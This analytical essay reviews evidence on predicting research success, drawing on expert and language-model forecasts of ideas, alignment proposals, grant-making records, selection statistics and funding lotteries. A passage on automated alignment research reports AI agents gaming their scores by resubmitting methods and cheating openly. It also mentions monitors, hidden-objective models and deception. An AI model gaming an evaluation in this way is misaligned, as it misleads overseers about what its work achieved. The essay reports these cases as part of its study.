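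Other signs, though, suggest that the experts were close to guessing. On average, each expert agreed with their group's majority 75 per cent of the time, but five people flipping coins would do so 69 per cent of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Wen and colleagues also report that the best expert on each topic was right 60.0 per cent of the time, and treat this as a ceiling on human performance. But they used the same 45 pairs to pick the best experts and to score them. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five coin-flippers would average about 69 per cent, so the 60 per cent is not evidence that some experts had real skill.

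The model's own skill is less doubtful. It was right on 77 per cent of the 1,585 pairs in the full test set, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. This may understate its skill, because they showed it each pair twice, once in each order, and counted an answer as right only if it was right both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25 per cent under this rule.

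Pairs of published ideas differ from the choices a funder faces because both ideas were good enough to appear in a paper, if only for comparison. The test therefore leaves out most ideas that failed outright. The remaining ideas are harder to tell apart, as strong grant applications are, so the experts might have done better with the full range.

In other ways, published pairs may be easier to judge. Each pair came from a single paper, and researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so a judge who could recognise the paper's own method would often be right. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their model was about as accurate when the newer idea lost as when it won. The descriptions may also have helped, which is harder to rule out. A language model wrote them from the finished papers and left out the results, but by then the researchers had probably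 revised their methods in response to their experiments, which cannot yet have happened with a proposal.

Wen and colleagues therefore also tested their model on unpublished projects from the study of executed ideas, pairing each new idea with the standard method it was meant to beat. The model was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6 per cent), with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. If the new idea lost in 21 of those pairs, always predicting that it would lose would have been just as accurate.

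### What newer models can predict

Later researchers have repeated this kind of test with other models and ideas. Most of these tests use measured results, whereas the TASTE benchmark scores models against experts' preferences between AI safety proposals.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from online rankings of methods. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on some of the pairs, and it picked the more successful idea in 77.1 per cent of the held-out pairs. GPT-5, a much larger model, picked it in 61.1 per cent without fine-tuning. The test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so text about some of the results may already have been in both models' training data.

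The small model did less well on unfamiliar material. On the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, its best version scored 67.5 per cent. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4 per cent for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had reached 77 per cent. On newer pairs from outside NLP, neither GPT-5 nor any version of the small model reached 50 per cent. These scores also count inconsistent answers as wrong, so they are still better than random answering.

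In other tests, models choose between programs that are ready to run. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models given a report on the data picked the better of two solutions 61.5 per cent of the time. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) found that three then-leading models chose correctly in 65 to 67 per cent of 1,000 pairs of solutions written by AI research agents. Even this modest accuracy saved time. When a research agent wrote 15 candidate solutions at each step and a model chose which to run, the agent matched in about 15 hours what it had previously achieved in 24.

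The strongest results come from predicting the effects of changes to an existing system. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on 269 such changes. Each change modified a working solution to one of eight old data-science competitions, such as estimating taxi fares. The models received the existing code, its score, the idea and the exact edit. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 per cent of the time about whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions explained 49 per cent of the variation in results (a correlation of 0.70).

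That correlation would probably be lower in ordinary use. Bansal and colleagues wanted a mixture of good and bad outcomes, so they asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. This widened the range of results, which strengthens a correlation. Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94 per cent of the variation in results for detecting toxic comments, but only 39 per cent for identifying dog breeds.

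Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For each extra point of actual change, Opus 5.5's predictions rose by only 0.61 points. Some flattening is expected, because a sensible forecaster who is unsure will predict something closer to the average. Someone choosing experiments needs the reverse figure, which is how much the score actually changes for each point of predicted change. Dividing the share of variation explained (0.49) by the slope of 0.61 gives 0.80 for Opus 5.5. By this measure, the models' predictions were too large. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 10 points, the actual gain was about 8 on average, and for the other four models it was about 6 or 7.

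Experience with a system makes it much easier to predict how new changes will affect it. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew on 2,653 real experiments in nine settings. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of new changes, first from a description alone and then with records of earlier experiments in the same setting. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the results with the actual order.

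| Setting | Description only | With records of earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model from scratch | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion model from scratch | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a model mathematics from another model's answers | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Training a model to write code by trial and error | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Making a finished model run faster | 0.54 | 0.88 |

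In the first setting, the records mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models, and the worst model with records did better than the best model without them. Records from other settings also helped, but less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five training set-ups.

These correlations are far higher than the 0.09 between NIH scores and citations, but the task is also much easier. The starting point is known, the change is fully specified, and a single number measures the result soon afterwards. Someone reviewing a proposal for five years of work on a gut bacterium has none of these advantages.

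Research also involves adjusting the plan as results come in. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems. Models and 24 human experts chose experiments one at a time, and the same AI programmer ran them for everyone. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with less than half the computing time (2.3 times as efficiently, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37). Some of that advantage may come from reacting well to results rather than foreseeing them. A reviewer who judges only the proposal cannot assess that skill.

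### Agents judging their own experiments

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) examined how well AI agents judge their own experiments. Six models read seven NLP papers from August and September 2026 and proposed five small follow-up experiments for each. Each model did this once on its own and once as a team of several copies. One run failed to start, which left 415 experiments. For each experiment, the agent set a threshold for the result in advance and estimated the probability of passing it. It then ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and obtained results for 412.

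Kanke graded the forecasts by their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a pass counts as 1 and a miss as 0. A lower score is better, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Base rate (how often experiments on the other six papers passed) | 0.240 |
| Fresh copy of the same model | 0.198 |
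| Agent that designed the experiment | 0.192 |
| Average forecast of all six models | 0.179 |

The agents clearly beat the base rate, but they beat fresh copies of themselves by only 0.006, which could easily be due to chance. The copies saw only the original paper and the five descriptions, while the agents that designed the experiments had usually also searched the literature and read the paper's code. The gap may be small partly because each description had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, so it may have included most of what the designer knew. Averaging the forecasts of different models helped more, as averaging several reviewers does.

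Three models graded the rankings by judging, from the results, which experiment in each set of five had the most research value. The agent's top-ranked experiment was the one they chose 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. Taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. The top-ranked experiment was ahead by only 3 percentage points, with an interval from 8 points behind to 15 ahead.

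In nearly half of the sets, the two were the same experiment. Agents tended to write down the obvious ideas first and then rank their ideas in roughly the order they had written them. Their first choices passed their thresholds 47 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for their last choices. But the first choices were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new. An agent that allocated its budget by these rankings would tend to run safe experiments.

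Three models made all the judgements of value, and two of them were also among the models being tested. The judges were given the results first and tended to rate experiments that had passed as more valuable. Kanke had no human researchers do the same task, so it is unclear whether people would choose better.

### What a description reveals

A precise description of an idea determines much of the outcome. In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues had two models independently implement the same 66 ideas, and the results were nearly the same for 58 of them. In most of the other eight, either the idea left important choices open, such as which extra data to use, or one model botched the implementation. In the study of executed ideas, one idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method, and the team dropped the project. Reviewers cannot forecast the result of such a vague proposal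 because it could turn into several different projects.

A small trial can improve predictions even when the ideas are already described precisely. Foster and colleagues let an agent spend five minutes running cut-down versions of the two solutions before a model chose between them. Accuracy rose from at most 67 per cent to 79 per cent. Half an hour raised it to 83 per cent, but four hours added only about one more point. Short trials therefore revealed much of what reviewers could not tell from the page, though this is less likely in fields where even a pilot study takes a year.

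Forecasts of whether an experiment will meet its threshold can also be poor guides to whether it will be informative. In Kanke's study, half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still produced informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, and a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive. Four agents proposed much the same experiment on one paper, and all four results supported the hypothesis. Three passed because their agents had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth missed because its agent had set it at 8.

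It seems even harder to predict from an idea's description whether other researchers will take it up. *TastyBench*, a small test from the LessWrong forum, used summaries of 38 papers on training language models to reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest. But the test included only published papers with at least 20 citations, so it left out the weakest ideas.

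*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-generated proposals with papers published in 2026. The proposals often included the problems that researchers went on to study, but much less often the methods they used. Proposals may therefore be better at predicting which questions a field will pursue than which answers will work.

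## How alignment proposals, grants and fellows have been judged

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. One project might train a model to stop agreeing with users when they are wrong, while another might test whether a monitor can catch a model secretly writing flawed code. Much of this work is meant for systems more capable than today's, so researchers may wait years to learn whether a method works on them. If a feared failure never happens, it may still be unclear whether the research prevented it or it was never likely.

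Papers are an especially weak measure of success in alignment research, because a paper can be convincing and wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI agents doing alignment research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. It adds that human researchers also make undetected errors, and that studies with the same assumptions and methods can all contain the same error. Ten papers supporting an agenda may therefore be much weaker evidence than they appear.

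### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

One response is to rely on experienced researchers' opinions of a proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how much these opinions agree. The team started with 93 proposals for Anthropic's fellowship programme, each describing about four months of work for one or two people. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated them, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in all.

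Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the new proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher) and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for scoring and four for discussion.

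Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher agreed with colleagues from the other pair about which of two proposals answering the same question they preferred. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

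Discussion did not raise agreement overall, just as it did not bring Pier's mock NIH panels closer together. After discussion, only the confident judgements agreed clearly more often than chance, and they made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Agreement among them rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but that rise could be due to chance, since each figure rests on only 65 to 76 comparisons. The gap after discussion between confident judgements and the rest is much less likely to be due to chance. Talking to a colleague may have helped the researchers recognise which of their opinions were well founded.

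The initial 53 per cent is low even for peer review. If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers whose scores correlate at r will prefer the same one of two proposals with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The UK reviewers described earlier, with a correlation of 0.24, would agree on about 58 per cent of pairs. Agreement of 53 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. But the safety researchers had a harder task, because the three proposals answered the same question, came from the same model and had passed several rounds of quality filtering.

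For the final benchmark, the team kept only pairs that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion, scoring the two proposals at least two points apart. Many of these pairs combined proposals written for different questions. The team also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

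The team estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen preference 77 per cent of the time. For many pairs, no colleague outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so the estimate often compares one person's score for the first with another's for the second. On the 50 pairs where the same colleague had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent. Both figures come from clear-cut cases, so a funder deciding between two proposals near its cutoff can expect agreement closer to the rate for all judgements, which was about half.

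Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time would probably fix many of these. But 23 per cent came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21 per cent from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. An experiment could settle whether a technique generalises, but not how much weight to give novelty.

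Nobody carried out any of the 135 proposals. The labels in TASTE are preferences, so the 77 per cent measures reliability and does not show whether those preferences predict research outcomes.

### Whether models share researchers' preferences

Baig and colleagues also tested 19 language models on the 92 pairs. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, and none of the others could be distinguished from guessing. Chance could explain even the top score. With 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would average about 60 per cent.

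Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. With more reasoning, its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent, or from 46 to 58 per cent when it had to score proposals one at a time. It also matched the researchers on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure came from the same set-up as the overall score, Fable 5 matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question.

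The models' explanations suggest a reason for the gap between models and people. When two proposals answered the same question, the models often preferred the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. So part of the gap came from how the models interpreted the task rather than from what they knew about alignment.

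The humans also had advantages. The preferred answers came from people who had talked to a colleague, and the team selected pairs on which they felt sure, while the models answered alone and had to answer every pair. The models did worse than researchers whose answers had been discussed and selected, but they may not have worse judgement than a researcher reading alone.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. By contrast, Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than the best human experts in the test by Jaffe and Sherburn described earlier. That test supplied the research problem, while the raters in TASTE also had to judge whether a problem was worth studying, so a model could be very good at one task and poor at the other.

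### Alignment ideas put to the test

Some alignment failures have benchmarks, so researchers can check whether an idea works. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten such failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (disguised requests that get a model to do something harmful).

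Each method could train the model for about half an hour on one processor. The team tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares (with three benchmarks, the cube root of their product). A method that closed 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the gaps would score 43 per cent, while one that closed 90, 90 and 0 per cent would score zero. A method also scored zero if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

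The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They spent up to eight hours on each of their 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The team then carried out every idea as written, training the model three times. The AI competitors were groups of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. They worked for up to 48 hours, received the score after each attempt and could build on one another's methods.

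The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The researchers presumably expected their ideas to help, so their results suggest that even people who have published on a failure find it hard to predict which fix will work. However, the scoring heavily penalized an idea that helped on most benchmarks but not on one.

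The study's comparison of human and AI ideas favours the agents. Their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while people contributed about four ideas per failure and could not revise them. If the quality of all the ideas followed the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would on average be 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only 1.0. The agents would then win easily even though their ideas were no better on average. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison. The headline figures in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* are that agents closed 85 per cent of the deception gap and people closed 20 per cent. These figures seem to compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea.

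In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one each, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Agents given a human idea had to try it faithfully first, but could then change or drop it. Agents in both groups had also read the same survey of earlier research, so the result does not show that human knowledge was useless. It suggests that when feedback is quick and easy to get, the starting point, which is what a reviewer who reads only the proposal judges, has little effect on how well a project turns out.

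For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark they never saw, and the selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which the team excluded. In most of these, agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier test on a different measurable problem, in which agents closed 97 per cent of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000.

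*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact that went less smoothly. The score the agents optimised often failed to capture the alignment question. The agents sometimes cheated openly, and researchers who looked through the long records of their work often misunderstood it. If people struggle to judge finished work even with all the records, their ratings will also be a noisy test of forecasts.

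TASTE includes opinions about proposals but no results. Chen's study has results, but nobody ranked its 30 human ideas before the team carried them out. If a few independent researchers had spent an afternoon ranking them, the study would also have given a first estimate of how well such rankings predict results in alignment, though 30 ideas spread over seven failures could have revealed only a strong relationship.

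### What funders have recorded

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports work on risks to humanity's long-run future, including risks from AI, also makes forecasts when it chooses grants. In an online discussion, *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, one manager explained that they score each grant from −5 to +5, with 0 meaning no impact. The manager hoped to use past scores to learn whether the fund should look for consensus or, as with golden tickets, support anything that one manager is excited about.

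Answering it also requires data on outcomes. In the same discussion, the fund said it expected to evaluate only a small percentage of its grants, because evaluation takes a lot of time. An outside review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), looked for traces of what grantees had done and found that quite a large fraction had little presence online. For those grantees, a quick search could not show whether they had produced nothing or had done work without publishing it.

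Missing results can make a success rate very uncertain. If a reviewer finds seven successes and three failures among 20 grants, and no information on the other ten, the true success rate could be anywhere from 35 to 85 per cent. Sempere kept the grant-by-grant assessments private. This may have allowed more candour, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the assessments with the managers' original scores. The review also covered only grantees, so it could not show whether the fund had turned down better projects.

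Range restriction would be milder in a study of LTFF grants than in one of NIH grants, because the LTFF funds a larger share of applications. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported that in late 2021 it funded 54 per cent of those that passed an initial screen. At that rate, a correlation of 0.30 among all applications would still be about 0.19 among the funded ones. A study would need about 215 grants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of that size. The late 2021 round had 34 grantees, so the study would need six or seven rounds of the same size, with a usable outcome for every grant.

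Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder now called Coefficient Giving, asks staff for more precise forecasts. Staff investigating a grant often estimate the probability of a specific event, such as the grantee reaching a milestone within a year. In 2022 it published a review of several hundred of these forecasts from across its work, most of it outside AI. The probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning events given a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time, but only modestly more accurate than always saying 50 per cent. The person who made a forecast usually also decided whether it had come true. Good forecasts of milestones also do not establish that the funder picked the most valuable grants, because a milestone can be easy to predict without mattering much.

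Smaller funders often describe their successes. In April 2026 BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, reported that it had made 77 quick grants totalling just over $50,000. Most paid for a few hundred dollars' worth of computing. It described six unusual grants as among its best bets, including money for meetups in Poland and New York and for someone to leave a startup programme and test a business idea.

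Those six grants total $26,000, about half of all the money, so they would need to have achieved far more than the typical grant just to match it per dollar. BlueDot reports that hundreds of people attended the Polish meetups and dozens went on to take one of its courses. For some of the others, it mainly describes what the money paid for. The announcement is a reasonable way to tell applicants what BlueDot likes to fund, but readers can't use it to judge how well BlueDot chooses, because it doesn't compare grantees with rejected applicants or results with forecasts made at the time of the grants.

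### Choosing fellows

Fellowships also make it hard to judge the project separately from the person. Staff at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote the 93 proposals behind TASTE and pitched them to Anthropic's fellows. If a fellow takes up one of these and publishes an influential paper, its success may be due to the fellow, the proposal or the mentor's supervision, and counting fellows' papers doesn't separate the three.

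Fellows' later careers are also hard to interpret. As with the research awards described earlier, fellows may do better than applicants who narrowly missed a place because the programme picked more committed people, or because it gave them contacts and a credential. A programme that reports only how many of its fellows work in AI safety doesn't even compare them with those applicants.

Admission decisions sometimes rest on forecasts that are easier to check than career outcomes. BlueDot rejects more than half of the applicants to its introductory course on AI strategy and about 75 per cent of those to its governance course. It says it uses the application to judge how someone will take part in small discussion groups, and that it has rejected people with impressive CVs who wrote three-word applications. Discussion leaders could check these forecasts within weeks by rating participants without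 knowing their application scores. This would take little work, but taking part well in a discussion is very different from doing good research.

### The case of sparse autoencoders

Funders and laboratories also back whole research agendas. A recent example in alignment is work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are tools for studying what happens inside a language model. The model processes text as long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list from a few "features" out of a very large set. Researchers hoped that each feature would represent a recognisable concept, so that they could eventually inspect a model for signs of deception.

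Early results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were encouraging. In 2024 Anthropic used them to extract millions of features from one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Google DeepMind released hundreds of SAEs for its open Gemma models. DeepMind's interpretability team then tried SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike the training examples. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, did better. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority, though it still thought SAEs could help researchers explore a model when they did not know what to look for.

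An experiment that Anthropic published the same month gave some support to that remaining use. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, and SAEs were among the tools that helped. Those three teams could also search the model's training data, so their success cannot be credited to SAEs alone.

Later work has continued to give mixed results, sometimes within one project. In early 2026 BlueDot published a five-week study by Ivan Wiryadi of probes that detect high-stakes conversations. The probes worked almost as well in Indonesian as in the original language, with the AUC on a Llama model falling only from 0.905 to 0.896. Wiryadi then used SAEs to look for patterns in their mistakes. On the Llama model, some features loosely related to finance and technical infrastructure were more common among the errors. On a Gemma model,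 he found nothing useful.

Early supporters of SAEs were right if they expected SAEs to find features that people could interpret, but wrong if they expected them to beat simple probes at detecting harmful intent, at least for the SAEs that DeepMind tested. A single score for the agenda's promise would have combined these predictions, so no later result could have shown whether the score was accurate.

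DeepMind's change of priorities was a new forecast of where the team's time would be best spent, made with better evidence than the first, and not a final outcome. Grading either forecast would require knowing what the same researchers would have achieved on something else. That is hard to establish, because an agenda that a laboratory declines to pursue usually leaves even less of a record than a rejected grant.

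## How much a weak prediction is worth

NIH's scores might have a correlation of roughly 0.2 with outcomes across all applicants, under the more cautious of the two corrections for range restriction worked out earlier. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in outcomes, but even a prediction that weak can be enough for a funder, which needs the few projects it picks to do better on average than the rest and doesn't need to forecast every project.

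### The gain from choosing

Measure scores and outcomes in standard deviations from their averages. If the relation between them is a straight line, a project that scores one standard deviation above average will on average have an outcome r standard deviations above average, where r is the predictive validity. Averaging over all the funded projects gives:

gain from selection = r × i

Here i is the *selection intensity*, the average score of the funded projects. When scores follow a bell curve, i equals the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the share funded. For the top 10 per cent, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above average and the curve's height there is 0.1755, so i is 1.755. The gain is therefore 0.18 standard deviations at a validity of 0.1, 0.35 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.4.

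Doubling the validity doubles the gain, but being more selective helps much less. Funding the top 4 per cent instead of the top 10 raises the selection intensity, i, only to 2.15.

The value of 0.35 standard deviations depends on how much outcomes vary. In professional and managerial jobs, where the standard deviation of output is about 48 per cent of the average, it means about 17 per cent more output. Research outcomes vary far more than output in those jobs.

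### When a few projects produce most of the results

The lognormal curve fitted earlier to NIH grants' citations (median 116, mean 291) has a standard deviation of 1.36 on the logarithmic scale (σ). If r is the correlation between scores and the logarithm of citations, then:

average of funded projects / average of all projects = Φ(r × σ − z) / p

where p is the share funded, z is the cutoff in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve lying below x. The top part of the formula is the share of all citations that go to the funded projects. With a validity of 0.2 and 10 per cent funded, it is Φ(0.27 − 1.28), or 0.156. The funded tenth would receive 15.6 per cent of the citations, which is 1.56 times what a lottery would give it.

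| Share funded | Validity 0.1 | Validity 0.2 | Validity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.42 | 1.91 |
| 10% | 1.26 | 1.56 | 2.30 |
| 4% | 1.33 | 1.74 | 2.84 |

These multiples assume that citations follow a lognormal curve, which is only approximately true. The curve cannot produce a grant with no citations, and it implies a standard deviation of about 670 citations, when the actual one is 574. Fitting the curve to the mean and standard deviation instead lowers σ to 1.26 and the figures for the top 10 per cent to 1.24, 1.52 and 2.18. The citations also come from funded grants, and outcomes across all applicants may be spread differently.

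The validities in the table are correlations with the logarithm of citations. Under the same assumptions, a validity of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.12 with raw citation counts, because a few enormous successes dominate the raw counts. A funder that used a correlation with raw counts as the validity in the table would therefore undervalue its reviewers.

Selection that raises the average outcome can still miss the best projects. At a validity of 0.2, a funder that picked ten of 100 projects would fund the best of the 100 about one time in five, compared with one in ten for a lottery. The funder would also struggle to tell from its own results whether it had chosen well, because the average outcome of ten grants varies by chance by about 60 per cent of the mean, which is more than the gain from choosing.

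### What the competition costs

Selection is expensive, and applicants bear most of the cost. *Reforming research funding* (Bornmann and Schweiger, 2025) cites an estimate by Graves and colleagues that applicants account for roughly 85 per cent of the total, decisions for 10 per cent and administration for 5 per cent.

von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, surveyed 195 astronomers and psychologists who had applied for US federal money. The average proposal took the lead investigator 116 hours and the co-investigators 55. Other surveys give broadly similar or higher figures. In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, lead applicants typically spent 25 days and co-applicants 6. An Australian survey cited in *Can’t We Do Better?* found an average of 38 days for a new proposal and 28 for a resubmission. It is unclear whether the extra effort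 pays off for the applicant. The American survey found no link between time spent and success, while in the survey with the 25-day figure, funded applicants had spent longer.

At 171 hours per proposal and a success rate of 10 per cent, applicants spend 1,710 hours for each award. If that is 85 per cent of the competition's cost, the total is equivalent to about 2,000 hours, or 1.2 years of one researcher's work. Suppose that time would otherwise have gone into research of average value. With a validity of 0.2, choosing by score adds 56 per cent to the value of each award, so the competition produces a net gain if a grant supports more than about 2.1 researcher-years of work. With a validity of 0.1, the threshold is about 4.6 researcher-years. A five-year grant for a whole laboratory easily exceeds these thresholds, but a small grant to one person may not.

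That comparison favors proposals because it assumes that the funder would otherwise know nothing. If applicants' publication records alone had a validity of 0.15, and adding proposals raised it to 0.20, the multiple would increase from 1.41 to 1.56. The grant would then have to support about 7.5 researcher-years to justify the work of writing proposals. However, writing a proposal can improve the project, and applicants can reuse some of the work.

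When a competition gets more crowded, the number of applications per award grows faster than the gain from selection. The news site Science|Business reported in *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded* that applications for the EU's Marie Curie postdoctoral grants rose from 10,360 to 17,000 in a year. The success rate fell from 16.4 to 9.6 per cent, and some proposals that scored 97 out of 100 were not funded. Applications per award rose from about six to ten, but at a validity of 0.2 the larger choice would raise the gain from selection only from 46 to 57 per cent. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) faces similar pressure. It received 1,451 proposals for its main project scheme in autumn 2025, and its *Annual report 2025* gives a figure of 944 for 2021.

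### The case for drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weaker proposals and the funder chooses at random from the rest. Some funders put every proposal above a quality threshold into the draw. Others fund the best proposals outright and draw only among those near the funding line.

Supporters of partial lotteries argue that reviewers can't reliably rank proposals near the funding line, and that a draw spares them from having to. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) quotes guidance from the UK Metascience Unit that panellists can "agree to disagree". Supporters also hope that draws will reduce bias and give risky ideas a better chance.

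The main objection to a draw is that it throws information away. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that if a funder knows how scores relate to quality, some fixed choice always does at least as well on average as any draw. The expected result of a draw is an average of the expected results of the choices it might produce, so the best of those choices must do at least as well.

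They still favour lotteries, because they doubt that funders know how scores relate to quality. Suppose two proposals compete for one grant and their ranges of plausible quality overlap. A funder that always picks the first may be picking the worse one every time, while tossing a coin guarantees an even chance of picking the better one. This is a good reason to randomise if a funder wants to protect itself against the worst case. It is less persuasive if the funder makes many grants and believes that higher-scoring proposals are even slightly better on average.

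The loss from a lottery depends on which applicants enter it. In the earlier example of ten awards and 100 applicants, with a validity of 0.2, funding the top ten yields as much as 15.6 average projects, assuming the 100 are a sample from a very large pool. Drawing ten at random from the top 30 yields 13.3. But funding the top eight and drawing two from the next four loses only about 0.04 of an average project. The loss from drawing from the top 30 is also smaller when the validity is 0.1, with a yield of 11.6 instead of 12.6.

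A lottery among proposals near the funding line therefore lowers expected results by almost nothing, but it also changes very little. A lottery across a wider range of scores gives more applicants a chance, but it noticeably lowers expected results unless the scores are nearly worthless or biased in ways that matter to the funder.

Lotteries can also bring back the arbitrariness they are meant to remove, since a proposal just below the threshold has no chance of funding and one just above it may have a large chance. In the 2026 paper, Goldberg and colleagues tested two lottery designs on real review scores and found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points. With an ordinary funding line, the same change can move it from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers propose making the chance rise steadily with the score. In their example,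 which scores candidates from 0 to 1, a score of 0.4 gives a 20 per cent chance and a score of 0.7 gives an 80 per cent chance, while the weakest candidate has no chance and the strongest is certain to win.

### What happened when funders tried it

The Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which give NZ$150,000 to early-stage ideas that might transform a field. Three panel members read each six-page application without knowing who wrote it, and vote on whether the idea is potentially transformative and viable (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020, *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*). An application with two votes in favour enters the draw.

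From 2013 to 2019, the panels rejected 308 of 394 applications, and 56 of the remaining 86 won funding. Reviewers therefore rejected far more applications than the lottery did, so any bias or caution in their votes could have had a large effect on which applications were funded.

In a survey of applicants, only 39 per cent of those invited replied. Of those, 63 per cent accepted the lottery for these grants and 25 per cent opposed it, but only 40 per cent wanted it for other kinds of grant. Winners were more favourable than people the panel had rejected. Seventy-five per cent of respondents said the draw made no difference to how long they spent on the application, which Liu and colleagues suggest was because they still had to convince a panel. This is the most awkward result for supporters of lotteries. If applicants do most of the work in a competition, a lottery that leaves their workload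 unchanged cannot save much effort.

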